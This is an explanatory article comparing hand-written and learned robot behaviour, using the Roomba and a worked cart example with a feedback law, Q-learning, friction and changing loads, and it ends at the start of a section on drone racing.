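# Hard-coding or learning a robot's behaviour: when each is preferable and how each shapes human feedback

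## The human, the robot and the environment as one loop

A robot is a machine that senses something of its surroundings and moves in them under the control of a program. An engineer can write that program rule by rule, using what she knows of the machine and the job. The resulting behaviour is hard-coded (or hand-written), meaning that a person wrote or derived every rule and number in it and no algorithm fitted any of it to experience. Alternatively, she can set up a learning algorithm, which uses demonstrations, trial and error or people's judgements of what the robot did to adjust the numbers in a general-purpose program until the robot does the job well enough. Many robots combine the two methods. The choice affects the robot's performance and also how people can change its behaviour, as someone will eventually want to do. With hard-coded behaviour they can edit a line of code, whereas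 with learned behaviour they may need to provide new examples.

### The basic terms, on a vacuum cleaner

The first Roomba, a disc-shaped floor cleaner that iRobot launched in September 2002, is a useful example because one of its inventors has described its program. In *Don't Fear the Robot*, Jones (2020) explains that the job needs at least two behaviours. Cruise uses no sensors and constantly signals the motors to drive forward. Escape reads two switches on the front bumper and, when one of them closes, signals the motors to spin away from that side. If both behaviours send a command at once, a piece of code called an arbiter gives Escape priority. The product that went on sale had some further behaviours to make it more efficient.

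The state is everything about the robot and its environment that matters for what happens next: where the Roomba stands, which way it faces, where the chair legs are, where the dirt lies. An action is what the robot does at a given moment, such as driving forward or spinning left. (How large a chunk of movement counts as one action is a matter of convention; Zech, Renaudo and colleagues (2016), in *Action representations in robotics*, found no accepted definition in the field.)

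The dynamics are how the state changes after each action. In the simplest case they are a function, s′ = f(s, a), which gives exactly one next state s′ for each state s and action a. If chance affects the result, they are instead given by a probability P(s′ | s, a) for each possible next state. Dynamics are nearly deterministic when the same action in the same state gives almost the same result every time, with errors small enough for the task. One machine can have both predictable and unpredictable dynamics. A Roomba drives forward on a bare floor much as expected, but its designers wrongly assumed that the brush's bristles carried dirt around to a comb at the back. When Jones spread crushed Cheerios on a glass table and looked up from underneath, he saw the brush flicking the particles into a chaotic cloud.

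The policy is the rule that maps what the robot senses, or its state, to what it does next. For Cruise, Escape and the arbiter together, it fits in four lines:

| Left switch | Right switch | Action |
|---|---|---|
| open | open | drive forward |
| closed | open | spin right |
| open | closed | spin left |
| closed | closed | spin in an arbitrarily chosen direction |

The table does not include the robot's position because, around 2000, a sensor to measure it would have added over $1,000 to the robot's cost. The designers therefore had to write a policy that did not use most of the state. The resulting random motion covers the floor, given enough time.

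A reward function assigns a number to each step or outcome, and a learning algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises the total. The two behaviours have no reward function because nobody trained them. To train a Roomba, someone would have to invent one, such as the grams of dirt collected minus a penalty for each minute spent stuck, and decide how many grams to subtract per minute.

### The loop and its two speeds

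The robot acts, the room changes or resists, the sensors register the result, and the policy produces the next action. *Grasping and Manipulation with a Multi-Fingered Hand* (2020) describes the robot and its environment as a coupled dynamic system, in which each side's output is the other's input. This is why nobody can judge a policy from its code alone. The four lines above clean a furnished living room but would drive the robot off an unguarded landing. This inner loop sits within the human feedback loop, in which a person observes the robot, judges what it did and changes its later behaviour.

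Researchers studying people who oversee automatic machinery described the parts of this outer loop long before robots did much learning. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) divides the supervisor's work into five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor, intervene, and learn from the experience. Feedback is almost immediate when the supervisor makes small adjustments during monitoring, slower when an intervention leads to new instructions, and much slower when what the supervisor has learned shapes the next plan.

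For robots, it is useful to distinguish a fast feedback loop from a slow one. In the fast loop, a person intervenes while the robot runs. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest case is a lift operator who sees a late passenger and presses the button that reopens the closing door. A Roomba owner who lifts the machine off a cable is also intervening in this way. The policy stays the same, so the robot will drive onto the cable again tomorrow. The slow loop revises the policy between runs, which removes the cause. Switching a robot to another of its existing modes belongs to the fast loop, and writing a new mode belongs to the slow one. The designer of a learning system can also connect the two loops by recording every intervention and training on it, whereas a correction to a hand-written robot has no lasting effect until somebody edits the program.

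At either speed, the person acts on a belief about the machine that may be wrong. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that an operator's behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems, regardless of how reliable it is. Jones reports that people who watch a Roomba invariably attribute intentions and intricate plans to it. So an observer who sees only a robot's motion can misjudge even a four-line policy.

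The person may also be part of the environment, standing in the robot's way or handing it things. For this case, *On-Robot Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* (2023) splits the state into a robot part and a human part. Engineers usually have an accurate simulator for the robot part, but nobody knows the dynamics of the human part before deployment, so the algorithm has to learn only those. Designers should therefore judge separately for each part of the system whether its dynamics are known.

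### Where the person enters

*The Model-based Approach to Autonomous Behavior* (Geffner, 2010) distinguishes three ways to obtain the controller that picks a robot's next action. In the programming approach, the programmer solves the problem in her head and writes the solution down. She supplies the policy itself, and slow feedback consists of editing it.

In the learning approach, an algorithm sets the policy's parameters and the person supplies demonstrations, rewards or judgements, which takes a different kind of knowledge from hard-coding. A teacher who demonstrates must know what the right behaviour is, but someone who only scores the result just has to recognise good cleaning when she sees it. But *A Survey On Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments* (2024) cautions that people may not understand the task or know the best way to do it, and that their feedback is sometimes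 incorrect.

The third origin is a model. The person writes down how the world works and what the goal is, and a program called a planner computes the actions.

### From fixed sequence to end-to-end network

Between a pure script and a wholly learned policy lies a range of designs, and most of the practical choices fall somewhere inside it.

At one end, the robot follows a fixed motion sequence, in which each action depends only on the step number. Engineers call this open-loop control. A welding arm that repeats one path all day works like this. If somebody shifts the workpiece by ten centimetres, the arm follows the same path and misses it.

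A state machine consists of named states, each with an action and rules for moving to another state. Geffner (2018), in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, writes such a controller as a set of entries (q, o, a, q′): in controller state q, on observation o, do action a and switch to state q′. The states give the program a memory, which the Roomba table lacks. A rule such as "keep turning for half a second after the switch opens" would need a second state. Hand-written programs in this style can grow large. Fabisch, Petzoldt and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Behavior Learning Applications in Robotics*, note that robot soccer teams commonly use special languages to organise hand-coded behaviours into hierarchies.

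A feedback controller computes its action from a measured error. To hold a wheel at a set speed, it might apply a motor voltage equal to K × (target speed − measured speed), updated thousands of times a minute, where K is a number an engineer can derive from the physics of the motor. An outside observer may not be able to tell this controller from a script. Sheridan and Hennessy note that supervisors who see and act only through a computer may not know whether the fine control beneath them is open-loop or closed-loop.

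The planner with a known model comes next, followed by designs that place a learned module inside a hand-written program. One example is a table-tennis arm that Mülling and colleagues built in the early 2010s. According to Fabisch and colleagues, it tracked the ball with a standard filter, predicted its flight from simplified physics and calculated analytically where the racket should be. The strokes, however, were learned. A person guided the arm through 25 of them by hand, and an algorithm learned how to blend them. The arm returned 74.4% of balls at first and 88% after an hour of play.

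At the far end of the range, one neural network takes in camera images and puts out motor commands. Levine and colleagues showed this in 2016 on a robot arm with seven joints. The network learned tasks such as hanging up a coat hanger or screwing a cap on a bottle. Each new behaviour took three to four hours of training. Vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written or spoken instruction directly into robot actions, now dominate this end of the range.

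### Why a planner is neither a script nor learned

A planner is hard to classify as either hard-coded or learned. In the classical version, as Geffner (2010) describes it, a person writes a starting state, a set of goal states, the actions available in each state, a function f that gives each action's result, and a cost for each action. The planner, not the person, finds the sequence of actions by searching through the states that f predicts.

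Suppose a cleaning robot has a floor map and a planner, and its owner moves the charging dock to another room. Once someone marks the dock's new location on the map, the planner computes a new route without any change to the program. A robot following a fixed script would drive to the old location. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) describes the difference in terms of goals. A reactive system has a response fixed in advance for each kind of situation, so its goal is only implicit and cannot be changed separately. A deliberative system represents its goal explicitly, predicts the effects of possible actions and uses a criterion to choose among them.

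The planner hasn't learned anything either, so it doesn't improve from one run to the next. Geffner's 2018 paper distinguishes learners, which derive a whole function from data, from solvers such as planners, which use a model to compute the function's value for each input as it arrives, without training.

*From model-based learning to model-free behaviour with Meta-Interpretive Learning* (2025) notes that a solver can plan ahead but requires knowledge of its environment. The solver must also search for a plan, which can be slow even with a perfect model. Geffner imagines an agent that must deliver a large package to either of two cells, where the nearer cell is closed to anyone carrying a large package. The usual distance estimates keep directing the search towards the nearer cell until it has exhausted most of the possibilities around it.

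A planner can also run on a learned model. The planning programs in *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a research platform for such models, search for the action sequence with the lowest total cost J = Σ c(sₜ, aₜ) over a fixed number of steps. This is close to the classical problem, except that a trained network predicts each next state instead of a hand-written f. Whether a planning robot's behaviour counts as hand-written or learned therefore depends on where its model came from. If a person wrote the model, the behaviour counts as hand-written, because no algorithm fitted anything to experience and a person changes the behaviour by editing text. This holds even though the text describes the world and the goal, and the search chooses the actions.

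### People in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm tries out actions and shifts the policy towards those that bring more reward. Taylor (2023) argues in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches* that a person has to set up this process and that, at present, the reward function comes from a human. Reinforcement learning nevertheless appears to leave the least room for a person, because the standard diagram shows only an agent and an environment exchanging actions and rewards.

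Taylor divides the human's part into five phases. First, people pick a problem that suits the method and is worth the money. Second, they formulate it by choosing what the robot senses, the reward, and a set of actions that is neither so large that learning is slow nor so small that it rules out good behaviour. Third, they choose the learning algorithm and whether to train on the real machine or in a simulator, and they can speed up learning with advice or demonstrations. Fourth, they decide when the policy is fit for use. High reward alone does not establish this, and Taylor cites a simulated boat that got stuck in a loop collecting reward and never completed its task. Fifth, after deployment, they decide when a change in the system or the business calls for retraining.

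Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) reach the same thesis in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. They divide the process into four phases (development, learning, evaluation and deployment) and stress that it is cyclical. In the evaluation phase, experts decide whether to deploy the policy, train it further or go back and redefine the problem. Taylor co-wrote both papers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

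This argument about how engineering projects run is hard to dispute, but it proves less about learning than it might seem to, because somebody also picks the task, approves the release and maintains the product for a hard-coded robot. Learning differs in the middle phases, where people specify a reward and supply experience instead of writing rules. Taylor concedes that better algorithms may reduce the human share of the work, but judges full autonomy unlikely in the near future. Some reduction was visible a year later, when the 2024 survey treated large language models alongside people as sources of feedback for a learning agent. A person still has to decide whether the model's feedback is good enough to train on.

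If people are in the loop either way, the choice is about what they should write. Geffner argued in 2010 that hand-written controllers put the whole burden on a programmer who cannot foresee every contingency, and that the resulting systems are often brittle. He also found learning methods limited in scope, and in 2018 he called their results black boxes. Both criticisms concern agents in general, and either may not apply to a particular robot. The usual view is that it is better for a person to write the policy directly when the dynamics are known and nearly deterministic, the robot is simple, and it needs only one behaviour. The Roomba easily meets the second and third conditions. It meets the first only partly, because its designers didn't know the customer's floor plan or, until late in the project, what the brush did to the dirt, but the robot sold very well with a hand-written policy.

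## One simple behaviour built both ways

A cart on a straight track meets all three conditions and is simple enough to build both ways on paper. It weighs 2 kg, starts at rest and must stop at a mark 1 m away. A motor can push it in either direction, and sensors measure its distance x from the mark and its velocity v. The numbers for this cart are illustrative, not measured.

### The hand-written cart

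The engineer writes the whole policy in one line:

u = −kx − cv

Here u is the motor's force in newtons. The term −kx acts like a spring that pulls the cart towards the mark, with k newtons of pull for every metre of distance. The term −cv acts like a shock absorber and resists motion. To choose k and c, she puts the policy into Newton's second law, which says that mass times acceleration equals force:

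m·x″ = −kx − c·x′

where x′ is the velocity and x″ the acceleration. Trying a solution of the form e^(λt) turns this into mλ² + cλ + k = 0, so

λ = (−c ± √(c² − 4mk)) / 2m

If c² is smaller than 4mk, the square root is imaginary and the cart swings past the mark and back. If c² is much larger, the cart creeps in slowly. For a given k, the fastest approach without overshoot lies on the boundary, at c = 2√(km). With k = 8 N/m this gives c = 8 N·s/m. Both roots are then −2, and the distance from the mark after t seconds is

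x(t) = (1 + 2t)e^(−2t)

This never becomes negative, so the cart does not overshoot, and it falls to 1 cm after about 3.3 s.

A larger k would move the cart faster. In *Lecture 4* of his MIT course on robot control, Tedrake (2009) notes that a linear law like this one can bring a frictionless mass to its target arbitrarily fast if nothing limits the force. With a limit, the quickest policy is to push as hard as possible towards the target and then brake as hard as possible. At 8 N, the cart would accelerate at 4 m/s² for half a metre, brake for the other half and arrive after 1 s. The one-line policy takes longer because it uses its full 8 N only at the first instant. Tedrake still uses linear laws because an engineer can analyse the resulting motion completely.

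Suppose the cart also faces 0.4 N of dry (Coulomb) friction. This friction resists a moving cart with a constant force and holds a stationary one until something pushes harder than 0.4 N. When the cart is at rest, v is zero and the policy pushes with a force of kx, so the cart can stick anywhere up to 0.4/k = 5 cm from the mark. Ruderman and Fridman (2022), in *Analysis of relay-based feedback compensation of Coulomb friction*, derive the same limit, friction divided by k, for this type of controller in general. This cart stops at the edge of that range because friction during the approach shifts the point where the forces balance to 5 cm short of the mark.

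A person who finds the cart stopped 5 cm short of its target can work out the cause from the formula. The cart is at rest, so c has no effect, and the force is 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 N, which is too weak to move it. She raises k to 40, and c to about 17.9 to keep the cart from overshooting. The cart can now stick at most 1 cm from the target, but the force at the start rises from 8 N to 40 N, so she may need a stronger motor.

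She could instead add a third term to the policy, an integral term, which grows for as long as an error remains, so the push builds up until the cart breaks free. According to *Global asymptotic stability of a PID control system with Coulomb friction* (2016), breaking free takes longer when the cart is stuck closer to its target, because a smaller error adds up more slowly. *Stick-slip and convergence of feedback-controlled systems with Coulomb friction* (2020) associates the integral term with "hunting", where the machine alternately sticks and slides near the target. According to the 2016 paper, the position eventually converges on the target, but Ruderman and Fridman deny that the integral term makes the target a stable resting point.

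Their own remedy is a constant extra push of 0.45 N towards the mark, about 12% stronger than the cart's friction. In the simplest model of friction, this removes the error. But real friction builds up gradually after each reversal, and they show that small oscillations around the mark can then persist.

### Calculating the best k and c

So far the engineer has picked k herself. She can also state what she wants as a cost and calculate both numbers. A common choice is to add up qx² + ru² over the whole run, where q is the price of being away from the mark and r the price of using force. Let V(x, v) be the lowest total cost still to come from distance x and velocity v. Under the best policy, the cost at each instant equals the rate at which V falls (on a frictionless track):

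0 = minimum over u of { qx² + ru² + (∂V/∂x)·v + (∂V/∂v)·(u/m) }

This is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation. Try V = ax² + 2bxv + dv². The expression in braces is then smallest at u = −(bx + dv)/(rm), which is the hand-written policy again, with k = b/(rm) and c = d/(rm). Putting this u back in leaves

qx² + 2axv + 2bv² = r(kx + cv)²

which must hold for every x and v. The x² terms give k = √(q/r). The v² terms give c² = 2b/r = 2mk, so c = √(2mk).

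The calculation uses the mass and the two penalties, but no data from the cart. In his published course notes, *Underactuated Robotics*, Tedrake (2024) does a similar check for a 1 kg brick on a frictionless surface and remarks that it is easy, since it needs only derivatives.

With q/r = 64, k is 8 as before, but c is only about 5.7, and the frictionless cart overshoots by about 4 cm because the cost function contains no penalty for overshooting. Tedrake's version also penalises velocity. Adding a velocity term pv² changes the second formula to c = √(2mk + p/r), and p = 32r brings c back to 8. An engineer can therefore choose the wrong cost function for a hand-written policy too, but she sees the effect on k and c as soon as she calculates them.

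### The cart that learns

Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in his 1989 PhD thesis, needs neither the mass nor the equation of motion. *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) analyses a version that stores everything in a look-up table.

For the cart, the person divides the track into 50 positions, each 5 cm wide, and the range of velocities into 21 steps. She allows five actions: push with 4 N or 8 N in either direction, or apply no force. The table has one number, Q(s, a), for each combination of state s and action a, which makes 50 × 21 × 5 = 5,250 values. Each is an estimate of the total future reward if the cart takes action a in state s and the best available actions afterwards. Ten times a second the cart acts, the program notes the reward R and the next state s′, and it updates one value:

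Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·(R + γ·max Q(s′, b))

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old estimate the new result replaces. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The last term is the highest value in the table for any action b in the next state. After training, the robot's policy is to look up its current state and take the action with the highest value.

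The person must also write the reward function. She sets the reward for each step to R = −(x² + u²/64), which expresses the same trade-off as q/r = 64. Suppose every value starts at 0, α is 0.5, and the cart is at rest 1 m from the mark and pushes with 8 N. The reward is −(1 + 1) = −2, and the value for that action becomes 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−2 + 0) = −1. The other four actions in that state still have the value 0, so a program that picks the highest value will try one of them next time. Information about the mark spreads backwards through the table slowly, because each update uses the value of only the next state.

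Visiting each value twenty times takes 105,000 steps, or about 2.9 hours at 10 steps a second. Twenty is arbitrary, and the estimate assumes that the cart spends no time on states it has already visited often enough. Watkins and Dayan's proof that the values converge to the correct ones requires the program to try every action in every state infinitely often.

If the engineer knows the dynamics, a computer can fill in the same table without moving the cart. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Underactuated Robotics Problem Set 2* (2009) gives students a finished program that does this for a sliding brick, leaving them to supply only the grid, the set of actions and the cost function. Hours of training on the track are therefore worthwhile only if something about the dynamics is unknown. They help in that case because the track's friction affects the cart's training from the first run, even if nobody has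 thought of it.

Learning can also be much faster than it is with this table. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that also had five actions. One of the researchers watched it and sent positive or negative signals from a game controller. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each, including the time to check them. Its policy was a set of weights on image features, so one signal affected its choices in many similar situations, whereas each update to the cart's table changes a single value. The team designed those features by hand, but recent vision-language-action models learn theirs.

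### The same mistake in both carts

Suppose the person works out her cost function in centimetres. A distance of 1 m is then 100, its square is 10,000, and the trade-off she wants becomes x² + 156u². If the sensor reports metres, the penalty on effort is 10,000 times too heavy.

The learning cart receives a penalty of 1 per step for standing still 1 m from the mark. With γ = 0.99, the penalties for standing there forever add up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A single 4 N push adds a penalty of 156 × 16, or about 2,500. The best policy under this reward function is therefore never to move, and a correctly working algorithm will learn that policy.

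The same slip in the hand calculation gives k = √(1/156) = 0.08 N/m. This cart doesn't move either, because a push of 0.08 N cannot overcome the friction. But the engineer can read k, compare it with the 8 or so she expected, and recognise the factor of 100 as a mix-up between metres and centimetres. The next run works after she corrects that one number.

She can see in the learning cart's table that "no force" has the highest value whenever the cart is standing still. She then knows what the cart will do, but not why. The cause could be the reward, the discount factor, too little training, or a motor that never responded.

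She could easily change the wrong number, the discount factor γ, which would hide the mistake. Tedrake warns that a discount factor alters which policy is optimal. With γ = 0.9999, standing still costs 10,000, so the cart would start to move. Three 4 N pushes cost about 7,500 and carry it roughly 81 cm. It would then stay about 19 cm short, because a fourth push costs more than standing there for ever.

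The proper fix is to rewrite the reward function and retrain. Editing the table directly won't work, because each value depends on the values of later states. If the program stored every step, a computer can recalculate the rewards and rerun the updates without another 2.9 hours on the track. Watkins and Dayan describe this kind of reuse and point out that it ties the result more closely to the experience the program collected.

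Even the intended reward function can leave the learning cart 5 cm from the mark. The total penalty for standing there forever is 0.05²/0.01 = 0.25, and the penalty for a single 4 N push is already 16/64 = 0.25, before the cart has gained anything. The first hand-written cart also stopped 5 cm short, but because of friction, so someone who only watched the two carts could not tell the causes apart. Both explanations start from a formula that a person wrote, but the hand-written formula gives the force directly, while the reward function affects it only through training, so its consequences are harder to predict.

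### An unknown load that shifts

Now suppose the cart carries an unweighed load that changes from run to run, so the total mass can be anything from 2 kg to 8 kg. Ruderman and Fridman list load, temperature, dust and wear among the things that alter dry friction. If friction grows in proportion to weight, it reaches 1.6 N at 8 kg.

With hand-written control at k = 40 and c = 17.9, the fully loaded cart runs about 12 cm past the mark, turns back and sticks nearly 3 cm beyond it. It stops because positive k and c make the motion die away whatever the mass. The engineer can prevent the overshoot by setting c for the heaviest load, at 2√(40 × 8) ≈ 35.8. Without friction, the empty cart would then take 3.9 s instead of 1.5 s to come within 1 cm of the mark. The loaded cart can still stick 4 cm away, and reducing that to 1 cm would require k = 160 and a starting force of 160 N.

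A better solution is to have the program estimate the mass at the start of each run by applying a known force and measuring the acceleration. The formula then gives a suitable c. Since the program fits one number to experience, the policy is no longer purely hand-written, but the engineer can still read and check that number.

The learning cart's table suits only the mass the cart had during training. Without friction, an 8 N push stops the empty cart from 1 m/s in 12.5 cm but the loaded cart in 50 cm, so a policy learned on the empty cart brakes the loaded one too late. None of the table's 5,250 values represents the mass, so changing a single value can't fix this.

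If the new load stays on the cart, further training will correct the table, but slowly. Humphrys explains that Q-learning programs lower the learning rate as visits accumulate, so each value becomes an average of many samples. After 20 visits, the next sample makes up only about 5% of the average. Another 2.9 hours of training would bring the new load's share to about half. A constant learning rate would adapt faster, but Watkins and Dayan's proof requires the rate to shrink.

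If the load keeps changing, no amount of training on this table is enough, because the same push at the same position and velocity can have different results. The proof assumes that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The person can restore this condition by adding a load sensor and including its reading in the state. With four load levels, the table grows to 21,000 values and training takes about 11.7 hours. Extra joints multiply the table's size in the same way.

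A half-full water tank would strengthen the case for learning. The water sloshes as the cart moves, so one estimate of the mass is no longer enough, and the engineer has to model the liquid before she can derive a policy. The learning algorithm doesn't need this model, but it needs sensors that capture enough of the water's motion to predict what the cart will do next.

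## When the dynamics are known and nearly deterministic

An engineer who writes a policy by hand has to predict what the robot will do. One equation was enough for the cart on its dry track, but it would not be enough for the sloshing tank. Many robots fall between the two, and the engineer has a good model that still makes small errors. Whether these errors matter depends on how large each one is and on whether the robot's next action reduces or increases it.

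### How small errors grow

Suppose an arm makes a series of moves, and each move ends 1 mm away from where the model predicts. Let e(t) be the total error after t moves, and ε the new error that each move adds. The error already present may also grow or shrink during a move, by a factor L. Then

e(t+1) = L·e(t) + ε

If the arm starts with no error, the error is ε after one move, Lε + ε after two and L²ε + Lε + ε after three. After n moves it is

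e(n) = ε·(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

This sum equals nε when L is 1, and ε·(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1) otherwise. With ε = 1 mm it gives:

| L | Error after 10 moves | Error after 20 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 mm | 2 mm |
| 0.8 | 4.5 mm | 4.9 mm |
| 1 | 10 mm | 20 mm |
| 1.3 | 43 mm | 630 mm |

An arm that measures each move from the end of the previous one has an L of 1, because an old error stays the same size. Pushing a box with one finger can have an L above 1, because if the finger is slightly off-centre, the box turns and the next push lands further off-centre. A peg entering a hole with a sloping rim has an L below 1, because the slope guides the peg towards the middle.

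The table shows the worst case, in which every error points the same way. Independent random errors with a typical size of 1 mm partly cancel, and after ten moves they typically add up to about 3 mm for L = 1 and 17 mm for L = 1.3.

With L = 1.3, motors precise enough to halve ε would reduce the final error from 43 mm to 21 mm, whereas lowering L to 1 would reduce it to 10 mm. Whether the dynamics are close enough to deterministic depends on the task. An error of 43 mm may be harmless if the arm is dropping a ball into a bucket, but 2 mm can be too much for inserting a plug.

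### Why sensing can make "nearly" good enough

Now suppose a sensor measures the error after each move, and the program removes a fraction g of it during the next one:

e(t+1) = (L − g)·e(t) + ε

With L = 1.3 and g = 0.8, the factor falls to 0.5. The error then levels off at 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 mm however long the task lasts, even though the engineer has not improved her model. In the cart's policy, the term −kx reduces the factor in this way.

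The sensor limits accuracy. If its readings are wrong by up to 0.5 mm, each correction can add 0.4 mm of error, and the total error can reach 2.8 mm. With immediate readings, g = 1.1 works better than 0.8 and leaves an error of 1.25 mm. But if each reading arrives one move late, the same setting makes the arm swing from side to side, and the swings grow by about 5% per move. The robot also needs spare strength, because corrections take force beyond what the planned motion uses.

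Song, Romero and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* that a drone could fly a planned sequence of commands without sensor feedback if its dynamics were deterministic and its model perfect. On a real drone, errors from unmodelled effects, such as aerodynamic forces, compound until it crashes, so each command has to depend on the state measured by its sensors.

Errors also compound in learned behaviour, where they can make the policy itself worse. Wulfmeier (2018) explains why in *On Machine Learning and Structure for Mobile Robots*, for policies that copy an expert's demonstrations. Most demonstrations follow a good path, so a small mistake takes the robot into a situation that its training did not cover, where it is likely to make a larger one. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a policy meets in training and in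 use. In the recursion, ε then increases with e. By contrast, a formula such as −kx still pushes the robot towards its target from ten times the usual distance.

People can teach a learned policy to recover, but this takes more work. Wulfmeier describes a lane-keeping system whose developers mounted extra cameras to the sides, so that the training data included views from off the lane's centre and the steering that would bring the car back. In other methods, an expert keeps supplying the right action while the learned policy is driving.

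### Changing the environment instead of the policy

In factories, engineers often make the dynamics predictable by altering the robot's surroundings. A fixture is a frame with pins or clamps that holds each workpiece in the same place. Once the pins have positioned a car door, a welding arm can follow its fixed path without missing the seam. The fixture also resets the error to almost zero at the start of every cycle, so errors do not carry over from one door to the next.

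Feeders do something similar for small parts. A vibrating bowl, for example, can move loose screws up a spiral track past notches that tip off any screw lying the wrong way round, so every screw reaches the robot pointing in the same direction. Fences keep out people, whose movements nobody can model reliably. The result is fixed automation, in which the robot repeats the same motion on the same objects in the same places.

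This arrangement also changes human feedback. When welds start to drift, a technician may replace a worn pin or put a shim under the fixture without changing the program. The correction takes effect on the next part, and she can check it with a gauge.

A fixture's drawback is that it usually fits only one product. A $50,000 fixture adds 50 cents to the cost of each door if 100,000 are made, but $500 if only 100 are. Fabisch and colleagues write that when a car is built several thousand times in exactly the same way, it is worth having a person design the process step by step. They add that a specialised machine is often even better than a robot. In their view, robots and learned behaviour become necessary only when the requirements or the environment change.

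### The case for calculating first

Fabisch and colleagues extend this advice beyond factories. They argue that if a precise model is available, planning and optimal control often produce a new behaviour faster than learning, and the robot doesn't have to touch anything before it has a solution. A robot that learns on the job has to try poor actions to find out that they are poor.

Their main example is collision avoidance. With distance sensors and hand-written rules or planning, it can be close to perfect and suitable for industrial use. A learned version has no safety guarantee, especially while it is still exploring imperfect behaviour on the real robot. Developers can now avoid much of the danger during training by using a simulator, but that does not guarantee that the finished policy is safe. Even a hand-written rule is guaranteed to work only if the sensors detect the obstacle and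 the brakes perform as the model assumes.

Known geometry also favours hard-coding. To move a robot arm's hand in a straight line, the controller has to convert the hand's velocity into joint velocities. An engineer can derive the matrix for this conversion, called the Jacobian, from the arm's lengths and angles. Fabisch and colleagues point out that a learned behaviour would have to approximate this matrix implicitly. Wulfmeier makes the same argument about camera geometry, where the equations are exact and a learner can at best approximate them. In 2018, geometric methods still outperformed end-to-end learning at estimating a camera's own motion, although he noted that the gap was narrowing as developers combined the two.

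An engineered system can perform a task as fast as catching a ball. The physics of a ball in flight is well understood, but the robot has to measure the ball's path and respond within a fraction of a second. Fabisch and colleagues describe a system that Birbach and colleagues built in 2011 for a humanoid upper body. Its vision program took about 25 ms per step and its tracking program another 10 ms. Together they predicted the catching point to within 1.5 cm, and the robot caught 80% of the balls.

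In 2019, Fabisch and colleagues considered it nearly impossible to learn such a catch end to end, because one network would have had to solve perception, tracking and prediction at high speed. Learned policies have since become fast enough for very dynamic tasks. Song and colleagues trained a drone policy that issues 100 commands a second, but it receives the drone's position from a motion-capture system, so engineers still solved perception separately.

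The model does not always have to be precise. Fabisch and colleagues cite work from 2012 in which Tassa and colleagues produced robust balancing and getting-up motions with an inaccurate model. They used model-predictive control, in which a program plans a short way ahead, carries out only the first action, measures the new state and plans again. Prediction errors therefore have little time to build up. With L = 1.3 and ε = 1 mm, a prediction is off by 2.3 mm after two moves and 43 mm after ten.

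### Contact, soft materials and air

Models are least reliable when the robot touches something. A peg 0.1 mm inside the edge of a hole slides in, but one 0.1 mm outside hits the rim and stops. L is very large for that one step, and a good model of the arm doesn't help predict which will happen. Friction also makes prediction harder, as it did when the cart stuck 5 cm short of its mark. Fabisch and colleagues cite researchers who turned to learning for manipulation because a robot can move objects only through contact and often has no precise model of that contact.

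Soft materials are hard to model for a different reason. A rigid box has one position and orientation, but every part of a shirt can bend separately. Tying knots and cutting involve the same problem. One group in the survey had its robot learn to fold a polo shirt because the group had no accurate model of the cloth.

In *Robot Motor Skill Coordination with EM-based Reinforcement Learning*, Kormushev, Calinon and Caldwell (2010) taught an arm with seven joints to flip an artificial pancake in a frying pan. The pancake weighed only 26 grams, so air flow made its motion less predictable. Learning from scratch was not feasible, so a person first guided the arm through a successful flip. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusted the target points and the stiffness of the motion after each trial.

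A motion-capture system with 12 cameras tracked the pancake, and a program scored each trial by how far the pancake turned, how close it was to the centre of the pan as it came down, and how high it flew. One trial in which the robot caught the pancake after a quarter turn scored 0.7. A full flip with a catch scored 0.9, the threshold for stopping. Fabisch and colleagues report the first successful catch after 50 trials, and Kormushev and colleagues needed fewer than 100 trials to reach a good solution.

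The robot learned a technique that nobody had written into the reward. Kormushev and Calinon, in *A robot learning to flip pancakes*, describe it as a stiff throw followed by a compliant catch, in which the arm gives way so the pancake does not bounce out of the pan. This is an advantage of learning over calculating from a model that omits the bounce.

Even here, much of the system was hand-written. The controller calculated the joint forces from the arm's known mechanics, and the algorithm learned only the motion to request. Fabisch and colleagues also note that the finished behaviour does not use the pancake's position. The cameras were used only to score the trials. The flip was therefore repeatable enough for a fixed motion to work, once a person or an algorithm had found the right one. Only a model of the pancake was missing, and an engineer who had watched the soft catch could have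 tried to hand-code that motion for the next robot.

### The gap between simulation and reality

A simulator does not remove the need for physical trials in tasks like these, because it is itself a model of the dynamics. *On-Robot Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* cautions that a simulator cannot capture the real world exactly. Policies that work in simulation fail on the robot when the difference is large. Developers can reduce the problem by measuring the real robot's properties during use, or by domain randomisation, varying the simulator's masses, friction and other values during training so that the policy does not depend on any single setting.

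Handling objects remains difficult despite such methods. Fabisch and colleagues describe a robot hand that learned in 2018 to turn a cube to any requested orientation. Training took about 100 years of experience, which only simulation can provide. The hand then averaged 26.4 successful turns in a row, in tests that stopped at 50. Vision-language-action models have since moved much of the field towards training on recordings of real robots. These recordings contain real contact and friction, but people have to collect them.

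The gap also affects hand-written behaviour. An engineer who derives a policy from the simulator's equations inherits their errors, just as a learning algorithm does, though she may be better placed to notice which assumption failed.

### Drone racing as a counterexample

Song and colleagues reported in *Science Robotics* in 2023 that a learned policy beat two of the best optimal-control methods at drone racing. The task seems ideal for calculation, because a drone touches nothing in flight and Newton's laws describe most of its motion. Both optimal controllers count as hand-written, since people wrote their models and cost functions.

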